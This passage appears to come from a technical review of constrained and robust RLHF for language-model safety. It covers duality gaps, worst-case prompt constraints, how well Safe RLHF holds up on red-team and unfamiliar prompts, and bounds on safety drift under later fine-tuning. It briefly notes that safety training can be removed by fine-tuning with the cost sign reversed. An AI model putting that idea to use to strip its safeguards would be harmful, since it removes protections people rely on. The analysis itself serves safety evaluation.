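This curve bends below the straight line between its endpoints, and the dual function depends only on the line. For ρ = 0.1, the best constrained value is 1.7273 and the dual value is 1.7545, a gap of about 0.027. Ma and colleagues use ρ = 1 and report a gap of 21/22, but no policy can meet that requirement because u never exceeds 2/9. Their construction does work for smaller values of ρ. If the success probability were known to be 50%, the reward would be the straight line 2 − u and there would be no gap.

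The agent could reach the dual value by choosing between two policies at random before the run. With probability 45% it would try to leave at every opportunity, and otherwise it would always stay. In an ordinary constrained MDP, a single policy that randomizes independently at each visit can match the occupation measure of such a mixture. But the probabilities it needs depend on how often attempts to leave succeed, so no single policy of this kind matches the mixture in every environment.

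The counterexample has uncertain transitions and a fixed starting state. The failure doesn't carry over to single-turn conversations, where the prompt is the uncertain starting state and the effect of adding a token is known. For any set of prompt distributions, the worst-case expected cost is the maximum of functions that are linear in the response probabilities. It is therefore convex, so the policies within the cost limit form a convex set. With a KL penalty and Slater's condition, the duality gap is zero when every policy is allowed. Two policies can be mixed separately for each prompt without knowing how common the prompts are.

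If the robust constraint must hold under every possible prompt distribution, it must hold for each prompt individually, because one of those distributions puts all its weight on the model's worst prompt. This case is relevant when a user deliberately searches for a prompt that the model handles badly.

Multi-turn conversations and agent tasks do have uncertain transitions, because the next state depends on a user's reply or a tool's output. But the counterexample still requires an agent that forgets its earlier choices. An agent with memory could choose at random on its first step and then repeat that choice, which would achieve the dual value. A language model with the whole conversation in its context could do the same, so the gap disappears again if the policy class includes every policy that uses the full history. Ma and colleagues mention a proof of strong duality for a different class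 of policies. The gap could return if earlier turns drop out of the context. Gaps due to a network's limited capacity also remain.

Because of the duality gap, Ma and colleagues train without multipliers. When a worst-case constraint is violated by more than a tolerance, their algorithm updates the policy to reduce the violation. Otherwise it works on the reward, and it keeps the best acceptable policy found so far. After T steps, the bound on the shortfall in reward is

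constant/√T + constant × c,

where c is the largest total variation distance between transition probabilities in the set. The second term doesn't shrink with training. In a small grid world, the agent trained on firm ground and then faced slippery conditions. The robust method was safe there, while its non-robust predecessor could break the constraint. Human replies vary far more than the slips in a grid world, so c could be close to 1 for a conversation, and the bound would then say little.

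### Tests on other prompts

The development of Safe RLHF shows that training a model on one set of prompts leaves weaknesses on others. From the second round on, Dai and colleagues had researchers attack the current model, and they added prompts that exposed weaknesses the original data had missed. They also changed the proportions of safety-related and unrelated prompts in every round. The constrained problem therefore differed from round to round, even when the cost limit stayed the same.

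Beaver-v3's 2.45% rate of harmful responses comes from an evaluation set with three parts: prompts written for the 14 categories of harm, prompts from public datasets excluded from training, and 10% of the prompts from each round of attacks. The last part resembles the attack prompts used in training. The 2.45% is an average over all three parts, so it can't show how much worse the model does on unfamiliar prompts alone.

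Results from other prompt sets are less favorable. In the evaluation by Peng and colleagues, GPT-4o judged 81% of responses from the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B to be safe on the Safe RLHF project's own test prompts. The overall rate implies about 44% on the other four prompt sets. Part of this drop may occur because those prompts are harder for any model. A fair test would compare it with the drop for the starting model, which had no safety training.

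In the audit by Pandit and colleagues, human evaluators rejected 10.5% of a Safe RLHF model's responses to the harmful XSTest prompts. The rate in the original evaluation was 2.45%, but the evaluators and possibly the models differed. On the harmless prompts, the audit counted safe responses, not refusals, so a model that refused every request would have received a perfect score.

The Safe RLHF-V results on VLSBench and MM-SafetyBench suggest that some of the benefit transfers to other test sets. But they only compare models, so they don't show whether the constrained model met any cost limit on the new prompts.

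Peng and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that RLHF generalizes better than direct preference optimization to data outside the training sample. If so, methods such as SafeDPO, which learn from recorded pairs of responses, would need particularly careful testing on new prompts.

Chamon and Ribeiro trained an image classifier that labeled 93.5% of ordinary test images correctly, but none after small adversarial changes to the images. They then trained networks with a constraint on the average loss over attacked images. These networks withstood stronger attacks but were somewhat less accurate on ordinary images, and their performance still dropped abruptly when the attacks became strong enough. Training on attacks of varied strength made the decline more gradual. The constraint thus helped against the kinds of attack represented in the training data, much as Safe RLHF's added red-team prompts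 did.

Single-turn evaluations do not test whether constraints hold over longer interactions. Dai and colleagues list multi-turn conversation as a possible extension of Safe RLHF. In a conversation, the model's earlier responses become part of its later inputs, so changing the model also changes the distribution of those inputs. Boero and colleagues tested constraints on individual data points in a task closer to agent work, classifying the workflows of language models on coding problems. They report that this training reduced the largest losses and made performance more even across data sources, but they did not test the safety of an agent's actions.

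### Further fine-tuning

Later fine-tuning changes the model instead of the prompts, and no theorem about the original policy covers the new one. The same reasoning as for a shift in prompts gives a bound. If the costs span a range R, and KL is the average divergence of the fine-tuned model from the constrained one on the prompts of interest, then the expected cost changes by at most

R × √(KL / 2).

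With a range of 60 points, the bound allows a change of up to 6 points at a divergence of 0.02 per response. At a divergence of 2, the bound equals the full range, so it rules out no possible change. Over a 500-token response, a divergence of 2 averages only 0.004 per token, which ordinary fine-tuning could easily exceed.

Boero and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a model to minimize its average KL divergence from the reference model on one set of prompts, while requiring it to give each correct response in the new task at least a set probability. To preserve safety this way, a developer would use the constrained model as the reference and include risky prompts in the set used to measure divergence. If that set contains only ordinary prompts, the divergence can be small while the model's responses to risky prompts change completely. The limit that Entesari and Fazlyab place on recorded safe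 answers depends on the choice of prompts in the same way.

Someone who controls the fine-tuning can also remove the safety training on purpose. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a bad actor could use their published data to train a model with the objectives reversed. A cost model that ranks responses by harmfulness can be used the same way, since changing the sign of the cost turns the penalty for harm into a reward.
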